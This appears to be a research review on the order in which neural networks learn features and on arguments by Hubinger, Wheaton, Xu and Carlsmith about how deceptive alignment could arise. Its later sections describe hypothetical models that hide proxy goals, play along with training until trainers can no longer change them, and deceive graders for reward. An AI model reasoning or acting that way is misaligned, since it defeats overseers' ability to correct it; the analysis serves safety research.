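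The evidence from transformers, the type of network behind most language models, is less clear. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD handled the new step nearly as well as a step of 2, while the model trained with Muon did badly. But the SGD-trained model failed too when the researchers switched to the cross-entropy loss that language models use, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that normally sit between attention layers. Language models usually use all three, so this experiment doesn't establish that they would learn shared structure better with SGD.

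Adam can also reverse the order. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes an experiment with four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle), each given a two-digit binary label, which allows 256 possible labellings. Ren trained a network on each labelling, always from the same starting weights, and compared the training time with the labelling's description length.

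In 8 of the 256 labellings, one digit stands for colour and the other for shape. Networks usually learned these faster than the 16 that also give every object its own label but follow no such scheme. Ren's explanation is that when the scheme is consistent, learning one example improves the network's predictions for others. Learning that a blue box is 00 also makes the network more likely to give a blue circle a first digit of 0, which is correct if the first digit stands for colour. In an inconsistent labelling, some of these changes are wrong and the network has to undo them.

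Across twelve set-ups with plain fully connected networks, the correlation between description length and learning time ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, so shorter labellings were faster to learn with both SGD and Adam. A small ResNet trained on images behaved differently:

| Optimizer | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.67 | no significant correlation |
| Adam | −0.51 | −0.29 |

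With Adam, the ResNet learned the longer labellings faster. Plain networks trained with Adam showed the usual order, so the reversal must come from the combination of optimizer and architecture, though Ren doesn't explain it. Ren also scored each labelling's simplicity by whether similar objects had similar labels, and by that measure simplicity had no significant relation to learning speed in the ResNet trained with Adam.

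### Architecture, scale and data

Paren compared a plain fully connected network with a small transformer on the parity problem. The input is a string of *d* bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the rule harder to find. Random label errors make the rule less reliable without changing its length, so Paren could vary length and reliability separately.

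The transformer handled unreliable labels better than the plain network but did worse on long strings. More data helped the plain network but hurt the transformer. With 10,000 training steps, the plain network reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but it failed on anything longer than 10 bits when every batch consisted of new examples.

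This was a matter of speed. On 18-bit strings with 80,000 examples, the transformer was right on only 50.6% of its own training examples after 10,000 steps, which is about chance, but it had learned the rule perfectly after 100,000. So a forecast in training steps could be badly wrong if only the number of distinct examples changed. When Paren doubled the transformer's width and training steps and used 30 times as many examples, the results got worse.

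These results show what each network had learned by a deadline, not the full order in which it learned features. The comparison between architectures is also loose, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate.

How often a feature occurs also affects when it is learned. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two easy features and two hard ones. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly but represented the rare ones more weakly, which the researchers attribute partly to rare features being learned later. In the linear model, if an input is 1 in a fraction *f* of examples and the label copies it, the strength of the link between them is *f*(1 − *f*),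 or 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. With equal starting weights, the rare feature would take about 2.8 times as long to become half learned, although the two rules are equally simple.

The order can even reverse partway through a single run. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, in *Bias in Motion*, studied a linear classifier that learns from a mixture of two groups, each with its own correct rule for the labels. They derived equations for the classifier's error on each group throughout training. Three properties of the data matter at different times:

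- At first the classifier does better on a group whose labels are mostly the same, because it can get most of them right just by recognising the group.
- Later it improves faster on the group whose examples vary more.
- In the end, if the learning rate is small, it favours the group with the larger value of ρ√Δ, where ρ is the group's share of the data and Δ is its variance.

In one of the paper's examples, the larger group has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the smaller group has a variance of 0.5. The classifier does better on the larger group at first, then on the smaller group, then on the larger group again. This final preference agrees with the formula, which gives 0.24 for the larger group and 0.18 for the smaller.

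The gaps between these phases can be long. In another example, recognising the group is a shortcut that works 90% of the time. The classifier learns this shortcut on a timescale of 1/(η(*v* + Δ)) and the correct rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η sets the learning rate and *v* measures how far apart the groups are. With *v* = 16 and Δ = 0.1, it learns the shortcut 161 times as fast as the correct rule. The classifier lines up almost perfectly with the shortcut before switching to the correct rule.

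Jain and colleagues saw the same reversals in a two-layer nonlinear network trained to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. In a similar test on photographs, changing the relative size of the groups made almost no difference until late in training. Early checkpoints from such a run would be of little use for predicting which group the final network would favour.

### How a head start reverses the order

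A pretrained model begins fine-tuning with a great deal of structure already in its weights. The mode equation shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a strong mode has strength 3 and starts at 0.001, as before, so that it is half learned at *t* = 1.33. A weak mode has strength 1 but starts at 0.1, so its half-way time is

*t*½ = (1/2) · ln(1/0.1 − 1) ≈ 1.10

The weak mode reaches the half-way point first. From a starting value of 0.001 it would have taken 3.45 units of time to get there, so the larger starting value cut that time by about two-thirds. Any starting value above about 0.065 would have reversed the order at the half-way point.

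The reversal doesn't last. The strong mode catches up at *t* = 1.45, when both are about two-thirds learned, and reaches nine tenths at 1.70, compared with 2.20 for the weak mode. To get there first, the weak mode would have to start at about 0.23. A forecast of the order therefore needs a threshold for how much learning counts as having learned something.

This calculation assumes that the network's output already reflects the weak mode a little. Pretraining might instead leave a model that represents a feature but doesn't yet use it for the new task. In the linear network, this corresponds to a large weight *p* in the first matrix and a weight *q* of zero in the second, so their product *pq* is zero and the mode has no effect on the output. Suppose *p* is 1, its size if an earlier task had fully used the same input pattern with the same strength. Solving the two equations for *p* and *q*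 then gives the last row of this table.

| Mode | Starting point | One tenth | Half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 3 | *pq* = 0.001 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Strength 1 | *pq* = 0.1 | at the start | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Strength 1 | *p* = 1, *q* = 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

The unused mode reaches all three points before the strong mode does. It has no slow initial phase because *q* immediately starts growing at a rate of *ps*. The network's outputs before fine-tuning would show no sign of the unused mode.

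Applying this to language models is an inference, since the equation describes a linear network whose modes don't interfere with each other. But if something similar holds, fine-tuning could produce a complex strategy before a simple heuristic, provided that pretraining had already built most of what the strategy needs. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about people who flatter examiners and hide their motives, but the pretrained model may have no representation of a quirk in a particular grader, even if exploiting that quirk takes only a short rule. Simplicity measured from a random start would then give the wrong order for the stage of training in which deception is most likely to be rewarded. Hermann and Lampinen's finding that the dominant features were already readable before training gives this some support.

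### Learned first, represented most strongly, relied on at the end

A claim that a network "learns simple features first" can refer to when the network becomes able to compute a feature, how much of its internal activity reflects that feature, or which feature determines its answer when two conflict. Hermann and Lampinen's colour and shape result was about internal activity, while their test with strings of ones and zeros measured which pattern the network followed. Neither directly measured which feature the network could compute first.

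Lampinen, Chan and Hermann separated the first two by training networks to report every feature, so the networks couldn't ignore any. A network received 32 binary inputs and had to report the value of one, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. It learned the easy feature almost at once and eventually reported both perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more, and its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

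Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared in those networks when Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs, which allows for the different ways a network can compute the hard feature.

In other experiments, the feature learned first was not the one represented most strongly. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects learned colour fastest and shape slowest, yet shape took up the largest part of their final representation. Convolutional networks without shortcut connections instead represented colour most strongly. The training method also mattered. With Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the fully trained network represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

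A weak representation can still control behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a trained network's activity along the direction for one feature, which flipped the network's output for that feature without affecting its output for the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift than the easy one.

The best-known test of reliance comes from Shah and colleagues (2020), who trained networks on pairs of images joined together. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to classify every example correctly. The networks depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Using larger networks, standard regularisation or several networks combined did not change this reliance.

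In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer network on these images. After ordinary training, swapping the digits made nearly all the answers wrong and swapping the photographs had no effect, as Shah and colleagues had found. Yunis then retrained from new weights while preventing training from using the three strongest singular directions of each earlier weight matrix. After several rounds of this, swapping the photographs caused errors more than 60% of the time. The networks were now using the photographs, though they were less accurate overall because vehicles are harder to recognise than digits.

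So this network could learn the signal in the photographs, but didn't when something easier was available. It is less clear whether the original networks had learned any of that signal without using it. Yunis trained probes to distinguish cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at a time. The probes were right 65% of the time for networks from the early rounds and 69% for those from the late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the probe was nearly as powerful as the network and may have done some of the recognition on its own.

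Yunis also tried Muon on the paired images, and the network still ignored the photographs. In the linear theory, a network trained with Muon learns all the modes at the same rate, and with digits and pixels Muon led the network to use both features. Its failure on the paired images suggests that removing the bias towards strong modes doesn't guarantee that a network will use a complex feature when an easy one is enough.

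The digit and pixel experiment has the clearest example of a feature that is present in a network but doesn't determine its output. Dragutinović and colleagues could read both the digit and the pixel perfectly from the last hidden layer throughout training, with either optimizer. They could tell that the SGD network followed one and the Muon network the other only by testing images in which the two conflicted.

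For deception, this means a probe could find knowledge of the grader in a checkpoint long before that knowledge affects the model's behavior, or in a model whose behavior it never affects. A model could also rely heavily on this knowledge but represent it too weakly for a survey of its strongest features to detect. Testing whether a model relies on what it knows requires an intervention such as Højmark and colleagues' belief test.

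## Which abilities must come first for a model to deceive its trainers

A model may know what its grader rewards and never use that knowledge to deceive anyone. Scheming requires several abilities at once, and some of them don't help a schemer until it has others. A forecaster might therefore predict deception by listing the abilities that scheming requires and working out the order in which training is likely to produce them, without ranking features by simplicity.

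### Four prerequisites

In *Deceptive Alignment* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave three conditions for scheming. The model must have a goal that extends past the next change to its weights. It must know roughly what objective training is selecting it for. It must also expect the threat of being changed by training to end eventually.

In *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023), David Wheaton, posting as DavidW, lists four abilities and argues that the order in which they develop strongly affects how likely scheming is. One involves episodes, where an episode is the period over which training counts results when scoring an action, such as one game or one conversation.

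| Ability | Why a schemer needs it |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Without a goal for the outside world, it has nothing to protect |
| Goals that span episodes | It has to give up something now for a gain after training |
| A concept of the training objective | It has to know what behaviour to imitate |
| Situational awareness | It has to know that training could change its goals, and how its own actions affect this |

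Models can be more or less goal-directed. Wheaton sees virtually no chance of scheming in a model whose aims are less coherent than a typical person's, and thinks it most likely in a model that aims only to maximise one quantity.

A model with all four abilities still might not scheme. Carlsmith adds that it must expect playing along with training to gain power for itself or for other AIs. If it thinks training will change its goals whatever it does, it has less reason to play along.

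### What each order would imply

The four abilities are having goals, having long-term goals that span episodes, situational awareness, and a concept of the training objective. They can appear in 12 orders, since a model must have goals before it can have long-term ones. Wheaton thinks scheming is much more likely if the model learns the concept of the training objective last, or at about the same time as it develops long-term goals and situational awareness. The concept comes strictly last in three of the 12 orders, but the orders aren't equally likely, so this doesn't make the chance one in four.

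| Order | What Wheaton expects |
|---|---|
| Concept of the objective, then goals | The goals attach to the concept, so scheming is unlikely |
| Concept and goals together | Training pulls both towards the objective, so scheming is unlikely |
| Goals, then the concept, then long-term goals | Training has time to correct the goals before the model can scheme |
| Goals, long-term goals and situational awareness, then the concept | The model can scheme as soon as it grasps the objective |

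The first row is his central claim. Suppose trainers want a model to follow instructions within ethical limits, and it already has a rough concept of what that means. When training starts to reward purposeful behaviour, this concept can become the model's goal, so the model doesn't need to develop a separate proxy. The concept may be wrong about some of the ethical limits. But the model doesn't represent this difference between its goal and the trainers', so it doesn't hide the resulting mistakes, and training corrects them.

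Suppose a second model has the same rough concept of what its trainers want, but its goal is to make paperclips. It can begin scheming immediately, using the concept to decide how to behave. Refining the concept will only make its deception more convincing.

Wheaton's argument assumes that training contains enough examples on which an aligned model and a proxy-driven model would act differently if neither were pretending. He calls these differential adversarial examples. He defends this assumption by arguing that a model has no need to pretend if its goal never gives it a reason to do anything its trainers would object to. So anyone who expects a model to scheme in training already accepts that such examples exist.

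This is only partly convincing. It shows that the examples exist once the model is pretending, but Wheaton needs them to be common earlier, when the model would still act on its proxy and reveal it. The examples might also distinguish between goals with different content but not between goals with different time spans. Carlsmith describes a model that learns to want gold coins over all time. In training, it may do just as well as one that wants coins only in the current episode, unless it gets a chance to give up coins now for more later.

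The argument also doesn't cover models that pursue reward directly, which Wheaton treats as a separate problem. Real graders make systematic mistakes, so a model that learns early what they reward could start deceiving them for reward sooner, even if learning this early prevents scheming.

### High and low path dependence

The order in which abilities develop may have no lasting effect if path dependence is low, because training then produces much the same model whichever comes first. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hebbar and Hubinger use the term broadly, to mean how sensitive a model's behaviour is to any details of its training. When path dependence is high, small early differences can produce final models that generalise differently, partly because learning one way to do a task can remove the pressure to learn another.

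They illustrate this with hypothetical features. Feature A helps C form and B helps D form, but a network can't have both C and D. If C goes with honesty and D with scheming, finding D in a late checkpoint would reliably predict how the final model behaves. In another of their examples, a component that forms at the very end of training destroys both C and D, so the same check would be useless.

In his talk, Hubinger cites evidence both for and against the idea that the route training takes affects the final model. Researchers fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, and some pairs of copies generalised almost identically while others differed completely. Reinforcement learning runs with the same set-up can also differ in whether they succeed. On the other hand, some networks that learn arithmetic perform poorly on new problems for a long time and then arrive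 at an exact algorithm, a pattern called grokking. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probability of gradient descent finding a particular solution was fairly similar to the probability of random weights producing it, given that they fit the data, which suggests that the route matters little.

Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about path dependence, which probably varies between training processes. If path dependence is high, an early checkpoint would reveal more about the rest of its own run. But if runs diverge, the point at which deception appeared in one run would be a poor guide to when it will appear in the next. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether predictability within a run trades off against predictability between runs.

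### Hubinger's route to scheming

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes six steps by which scheming could develop when path dependence is high. Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are varied enough that a model eventually has to understand exactly what its trainers want. His running example comes from an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Moving the coin would expose the mistake, and he imagines trainers making similar changes for every proxy they can find.

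1. Early in training, the model acquires proxies, such as going right or a crude coin detector.
2. Gradient descent improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together. Most of the early gains come from knowledge, because finding something that correlates with the objective is easier than learning enough to achieve it.
3. The model learns how training works, either from text about machine learning or because it needs to understand its own situation to act effectively.
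4. It now knows more about what its trainers want than its proxies express, so training could improve its performance by connecting its behaviour to this knowledge.
5. A small change turns a proxy into a long-term goal. The model used to want coins in this episode and now wants them forever. Its existing ability to plan tells it to do what the trainers want until they can no longer change it.
6. Its performance is now as good as its knowledge allows. Any other long-term goal would produce the same behaviour, so training has almost no reason to change the one it has.

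Hubinger thinks an honest model would need many more corrections. One route would be to perfect the proxies before the model learns about training, but he considers this very unlikely because each improvement to a nearly correct proxy helps less than the last. The other would be to replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own concept of what its trainers want.

He compares the pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This usually leads it to its mother, but it fails if a human raised the duckling. Learning more about mothers doesn't help, because the duckling only cared about the first thing it saw. Training would have to correct the pointer each time an example exposed such a mistake. A schemer would need no correction, because it changes its behaviour as soon as it learns what its trainers want.

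In this comparison, the schemer can use everything it knows, while the honest model has to wait for corrections. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, asks why training couldn't skip the wait by making the objective itself the model's goal, since the model already understands the objective by step 4. He also points out that a model seeking reward only within the current episode would perform at least as well as a schemer. The gap in step 4 therefore explains why training would replace the proxies, but not why it would replace them with scheming.

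### What each gradient step rewards

Mark Xu (2020) makes the case in more detail in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, comparing how much a model gains from a small step towards each outcome. If a proxy agrees with the training objective in 99% of cases, only the other 1% can reveal the difference, so the benefit of improving the proxy falls by 99%. Xu's example of a faulty pointer is a model that should protect swans but protects only white ones, which training can't correct until the training data includes a black swan.

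Taken literally, the slowdown is fairly mild. Let ε be the fraction of cases in which the proxy and the objective disagree, and suppose that training reduces it at a rate proportional to ε:

dε/d*t* = −*c*ε

Each tenfold reduction in the error rate then takes the same time, 2.3/*c*. Starting from complete disagreement, the proxy would take only four times as long to reach one error in 10,000 as to reach one in ten. Honest alignment would take much longer if the remaining errors were so different that correcting one did not help correct the others.

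Trainers can also speed this up by adding examples that expose the model's current proxy. If a model that should pick apples has learned to take round red things off trees, they can hang red ornaments and light bulbs on the trees. Xu replies that these examples don't favour honesty over scheming, since a schemer that understands the objective will leave the ornaments alone too. This reply works only if scheming comes first, because a model that doesn't yet scheme will take the ornaments and training will correct it.

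Xu expects a model to learn about training as a by-product of learning about the world, and this knowledge should also make it better at scheming. But the benefit may not be immediate. Suppose most pictures in a classifier's training set show cats, and all the classifier understands about training is that answering "cat" usually earns a reward. If it acts on this, it will do worse than if it had followed its proxy. Deception might therefore appear some time after the first signs of situational awareness.

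Xu illustrates the race with a toy model in which four quantities rise from 0 towards 1 with diminishing returns: knowledge of the environment, quality of the proxy, quality of the pointer, and general capability. Scheming becomes possible at step 125, when knowledge and capability have both passed their thresholds. The pointer is still far from accurate at that step, and it stops improving afterwards. Xu chose the curves and thresholds, so the example shows only that a model could become able to scheme before it becomes honest. If the pointer improved faster or the threshold for scheming were higher, honesty would come first.

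### Whether a goal can become long-term in small steps

In reply to Wheaton's post, Hubinger wrote that the order probably matters a great deal, at least if path dependence is high, and pointed to the discussion of sequence in his own talk. Wheaton answered that the talk covers only the point at which a model learns about training. In it, Hubinger assumes that a model has goals before it has any grasp of the objective, and that training produces long-term goals because they improve performance.

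Wheaton and Hubinger nevertheless describe a similar intermediate stage, in which a model understands the training objective but has a proxy goal that doesn't yet extend to later episodes. Wheaton expects training to correct the proxy at this point, while Hubinger expects training to make it long-term.

Wheaton's main objection is that gradient descent responds only to the effects of tiny changes. Suppose a model can either gain one coin now by openly following its proxy, or play along and gain 1,000 coins when oversight ends, 1,000 episodes later. If it values each episode at a fraction *d* of the one before, playing along is worth 1,000 × *d*¹⁰⁰⁰ coins to it. This is more than one coin only if *d* is above about 0.993. At 0.99, it is 0.04 coins. Training could raise *d* from 0 to 0.99 without making the model scheme, so these increases would not improve performance, and they would reduce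 it if the model began to neglect the current episode.

He adds that long-term goals and situational awareness each help a schemer only if it has the other, so a model that lacks both gets no benefit from a little more of either. The two-matrix network had the same problem near its starting point, and giving one matrix a head start solved it. Likewise, a model might become situationally aware because this helps with ordinary tasks. Long-term goals could then start to help, although they would still have to pass the threshold.

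Carlsmith shares the doubt about small steps. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that a tiny adjustment to the man's synapses could make him care mainly about the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, because people have wrongly doubted that evolution could produce eyes in small steps. One of a model's many drives might also already be long-term. If that drive led the model to play along with its training to some extent, training could gradually strengthen the drive.

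Alternatively, the goal may never have had a time limit. Xu argues that caring about apples is simpler than caring about apples only in the current episode. If so, training wouldn't have to lengthen the goal's time horizon, and Wheaton's threshold wouldn't be an obstacle.

Training that could turn a proxy goal into a schemer's goal could also correct it to the intended goal, and Carlsmith considers which change would be smaller. If the intended goal is to get gold coins, a model that wants round gold objects is already close to it. If the model's goal is spread across many habits instead of held in a separate component, switching to long-term planning would be harder still, because all those habits are directed at results within the episode. However, a great many goals would lead to scheming, so one of them may be close to any starting point. This argument depends on those goals being scattered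 widely among the possible goals. They all have to reach beyond the episode, so they may all be far from where the model starts.

### Goals that form before or after situational awareness

Carlsmith identifies three ways a model could come to care about what happens beyond the episode. The goal may arise by chance, either before or after the model gains situational awareness, or training may create the goal because it leads to scheming.

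In the first case, a model wants coins over all time before it knows that other episodes exist. When it learns about training, it realises that it should play along. This order worries Wheaton most, provided that the concept of the objective also comes late. But it also gives trainers the best chance to intervene, because a model that is unaware of training doesn't hide its goal. If trainers offer the model fewer coins now for more later, it will accept, and training can penalise the choice. Ordinary training already penalises some behaviour of this kind. For example, a model that spends five minutes of a maths test writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century will get a low score. The trainers still have to think of the right tests and finish them before the model becomes aware of training.

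The second case is harder for both Wheaton and Hubinger to explain. Carlsmith describes an AI scientist that understands its training but doesn't yet exploit it. Its goals keep changing, and it begins to scheme only once it wants to understand as much of the universe as possible. Wheaton would expect training to have corrected its goals by then. In Hubinger's account, the model's goals settle soon after it learns about training. Carlsmith thinks training may have enough slack to prevent either outcome, because a model could keep a goal that earns somewhat less than the maximum reward. Someone monitoring the model for situational awareness would then see no change when scheming began, because the model already knew about its training.

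The third case is Hubinger's, and it depends on whether small steps can make a goal long-term.

Dating the change would be hard in any of these cases, because a model may not measure time as people do. For example, it might learn to finish its tasks within 100 clicks, but that wouldn't determine whether it will care about next month once it works in the real world. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely.

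### What pretraining changes

Hubinger's story begins with a model that has proxy goals and little knowledge, but a language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge and probably few goals of its own. Pretraining scores each token separately, so a model gains nothing by predicting one word badly to improve its prediction of another. Wheaton concludes that pretrained models almost certainly lack dangerous goals, but already have concepts of following instructions and behaving ethically. Trainers can also tell them in plain language what to do. The model would then have a concept of the training objective before it has goals, which is the safest of Wheaton's orders.

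The same text also describes machine learning. Hubinger says language models know many facts about training because they have to predict research papers, but in 2022 he thought they did not yet apply those facts to themselves. Wheaton argues that pretraining gives them little reason to do so, since most web pages contain no sign that a model is reading them. Carlsmith is more worried because he thinks a capable pretrained model may need only to recognise its own situation, in which case trainers would have little time to correct its goals before it could start hiding them.

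If the concept of the objective and situational awareness both come from pretraining, only two of the 12 orders remain, one for each ability coming first. Neither is among Wheaton's dangerous orders. But in both, the model is situationally aware before it has any goals. This rules out the first of Carlsmith's three cases, so trainers lose the period in which they could safely test for long-term goals. Carlsmith credits Hubinger with observing that goals forming after awareness would then be the default way for a schemer to arise.

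The model must still acquire goals, and those goals must become long-term. Wheaton expects long-term goals to develop slowly, because developers will start with short tasks, and rewarding a plan that takes years would require years of data. Carlsmith sees commercial pressure toward long-term goals, for instance to build a model that makes a company as much money as possible over the next year. He adds that current safety training may already encourage concern for what happens after the episode ends, since it teaches models to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for decades.

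These disagreements lead to very different estimates. Wheaton puts the chance of scheming by default below 1% for AI powerful enough to transform society. Carlsmith's estimate is higher, at about 25%, partly because it applies only to models that are already goal-directed and situationally aware.

### Which parts depend on simplicity

The four prerequisites follow from what scheming is, just as a person has to know a game's rules before planning to cheat at it. They would therefore hold even if situational awareness were simpler than the crudest proxy. A model can't begin scheming until it has all four, but having them doesn't determine how soon it will start, or whether it will.

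Dependency and simplicity usually predict the same order when a network starts from random weights, because a strategy is normally more complex than any of its parts. They can disagree once training has built the parts, because the order then depends on how much training still has to add. Hubinger's fifth step is an example. He thinks a single small change is enough to turn an existing model into a schemer, even if the whole schemer is very complex. When path dependence is high, he sets aside the complexity of finished models and compares only the length of each path and the performance gained along it.

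Simplicity matters at a few points in the argument. The first step assumes that crude proxies come early, which fits what researchers have seen in image classifiers and game-playing agents. Xu's claim that goals have no time limit by default is also about simplicity, as is Hubinger's suggestion that pretraining may not lead to scheming because predicting text is a simple objective, which a model could adopt without a long series of corrections. Carlsmith adds that a schemer's extra reasoning may be a greater burden early in training, when the model has less capacity to spare. The argument about diminishing returns, by contrast, depends mainly on how often training exposes a proxy's mistakes.

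If a model learns during pretraining both what its trainers want and how they train, needing that knowledge first would do little to delay scheming relative to proxy heuristics during reinforcement learning. When scheming starts would then depend mostly on when the model's goals become long-term, and neither Wheaton nor Hubinger offers a way to predict that.

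## Whether a deceptive model is simpler than an honest one

The forecast's third premise compares deceptive strategies with proxy heuristics. In the second half of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger instead argues that a deceptive model is simpler than an equally capable honest one. For this argument, he assumes low path dependence and expects training to end at the simplest model that fits the data. If he is right, a bias towards simplicity could favour crude proxies early in training and deception at the end.

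### The argument from simple goals

Hubinger again assumes training tasks varied enough to rule out crude proxies, which would make mistakes. He then divides a model into a world model (what it knows), a search procedure (how it works out what to do) and a goal. If *K* is the length of the code needed to write something down, then roughly

*K*(model) = *K*(world model) + *K*(search procedure) + *K*(goal)

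All the remaining candidates have to understand the same world and plan equally well, so he treats the first two terms as equal and compares only the goals. He illustrates the candidates with Buck Shlegeris's analogy of three people who all follow the Bible.

| Model | What its goal has to specify | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the intended goal | everything the trainers want | Jesus, who has the same values as God |
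| Points to the intended goal | where to find out what the trainers want | Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says |
| Schemer | any simple long-term goal | Blaise Pascal, who wants to avoid hell |

The schemer's goal can be short because the model infers the rest as it runs, including that it should play along with training. Hubinger stresses that this conclusion can exist in the activations alone, the temporary values a network computes for each input, so it takes up no space in the weights. A more complicated training objective makes the two honest goals longer but leaves the schemer's the same length, so he expects the schemer to be the simplest of the three once the objective is complicated enough.

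He also argues from the number of goals that would produce each kind of model. Only one goal is exactly right and a few pointers lead to it, while an enormous number of long-term goals would motivate scheming. Carlsmith doubts that this count settles much, because training may favour one kind of model however many goals would produce it. For example, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. But Carlsmith accepts a looser version of the argument, in which the number of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

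### What the schemer also has to represent

A schemer's saving in simplicity may vanish when we count everything it needs. To do well in training, it must locate the training objective in its world model and direct its behaviour towards that objective. An honest model could use the same entry as its goal, so it would need only a pointer to the objective rather than a second copy.

This removes most of the schemer's advantage over a model that spells out the whole objective. What remains is the difference between two pointers, one to the training objective and one to whichever long-term goal is cheapest to point at. Call their lengths *P* and *L*, and let *E* be the length of any extra machinery that the schemer needs for reasoning about training and deciding when to stop cooperating. The schemer is simpler only if

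*L* + *E* < *P*

Hubinger in effect sets *E* to zero, because a general search procedure could do this reasoning without any additions. Carlsmith is less sure, especially for a model whose goals are spread across many habits, since planning to deceive might then need extra parameters.

The objection works better for a reward-seeking model than for an honest one. A schemer needs an entry that describes what training rewards, and a model with that entry as its goal would be a reward-seeker. If the grader makes mistakes, an honest model needs a different entry that describes what the trainers meant. Hubinger assumes very thorough training, which removes this difference, but real training may not.

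### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith tries to put an upper limit on the saving. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so leaving one out would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

The saving is far smaller with pointers. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, can give each one a different 50-bit address. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an honest goal of average length would take at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest goal, which is one part in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

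Whether 50 bits is negligible depends on why training would favour simplicity. Carlsmith considers two possible reasons. A simpler goal might free parameters for earning more reward, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. Or training might favour simpler models even when they earn the same reward. If each extra bit of complexity then halved a model's probability, as Hubinger's comparison suggests, a 50-bit advantage would make the schemer about a quadrillion times as likely.

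Hubinger measures the gap in bits too. He thinks trainers could probably overcome a 10-bit advantage for scheming, but a 10,000-bit advantage might require a fundamentally different training process. He doesn't know how large the gap is, but in the comments under the talk he says a gap of only one or two bits would surprise him.

Carlsmith suggests that a little training could overcome even a large advantage. If schemers outnumbered other models by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 and each step of gradient descent halved the possibilities, 100 steps would be enough. But a step can favour honesty only if training responds to some difference between the two kinds of model. They behave identically in Hubinger's set-up, so the difference would have to be something like the extra reasoning a schemer does.

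The argument also implies that if training selects strongly for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, schemers should have the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to the training tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is trained to collect gold coins but ends up trying to maximise hydrogen, which he finds implausible. He also points out that if training keeps simplifying a model's goal, the model can't protect that goal by complying with training, which removes a common motive for scheming.

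### What the extra reasoning costs

A schemer has to work out that it should do well in training and keep checking whether it can safely stop. Sabotaging its trainers' work in the meantime would take more effort still, because it would have to avoid getting caught. An honest model doesn't have to do any of this, and Hubinger agrees that scheming is slower.

Carlsmith considers a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, the decision uses 0.1% of the available computation. By his more generous estimate, having a simpler goal would free up only 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra computation needed for scheming probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though he calls the calculation hazy. For instance, some networks could do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task.

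A schemer might also reach the decision once and reuse it over many episodes. If ten steps of reasoning served 1,000 inputs instead of one, they would take up an average of 0.0001% of the computation, the same percentage as the parameter saving. However, a model without a separate memory could keep the decision between episodes only in its weights, which would make the model more complex. Carlsmith notes that training might then keep the stored decision, "do well in training", and discard the goal that led to it. The result of checking for a chance to escape would be harder to store, since it can change.

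Trainers could try to make speed matter more, but Hubinger doubts that this would produce useful models. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly did worst on new text. Carlsmith mentions Rohin Shah's reply that current models don't fit their training data perfectly, which makes the experiment a weaker guide to them. Carlsmith also warns that differences as small as 0.1% could matter less than ordinary choices such as when to stop training.

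### Evidence from grokking

These comparisons matter most if training selects the simplest model that fits the data. Hubinger cites grokking as one piece of evidence that it does. In grokking, networks memorise their arithmetic training examples long before they find the exact algorithm.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the delay before a network generalises to competition between two circuits, or groups of weights that work together. The network learns the memorising circuit quickly, but that circuit is inefficient, meaning that it needs larger weights to give equally confident answers. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, at least when the dataset is large enough. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually favours the efficient circuit. If simplicity is measured by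 the size of the weights, the network therefore learns the simpler solution later.

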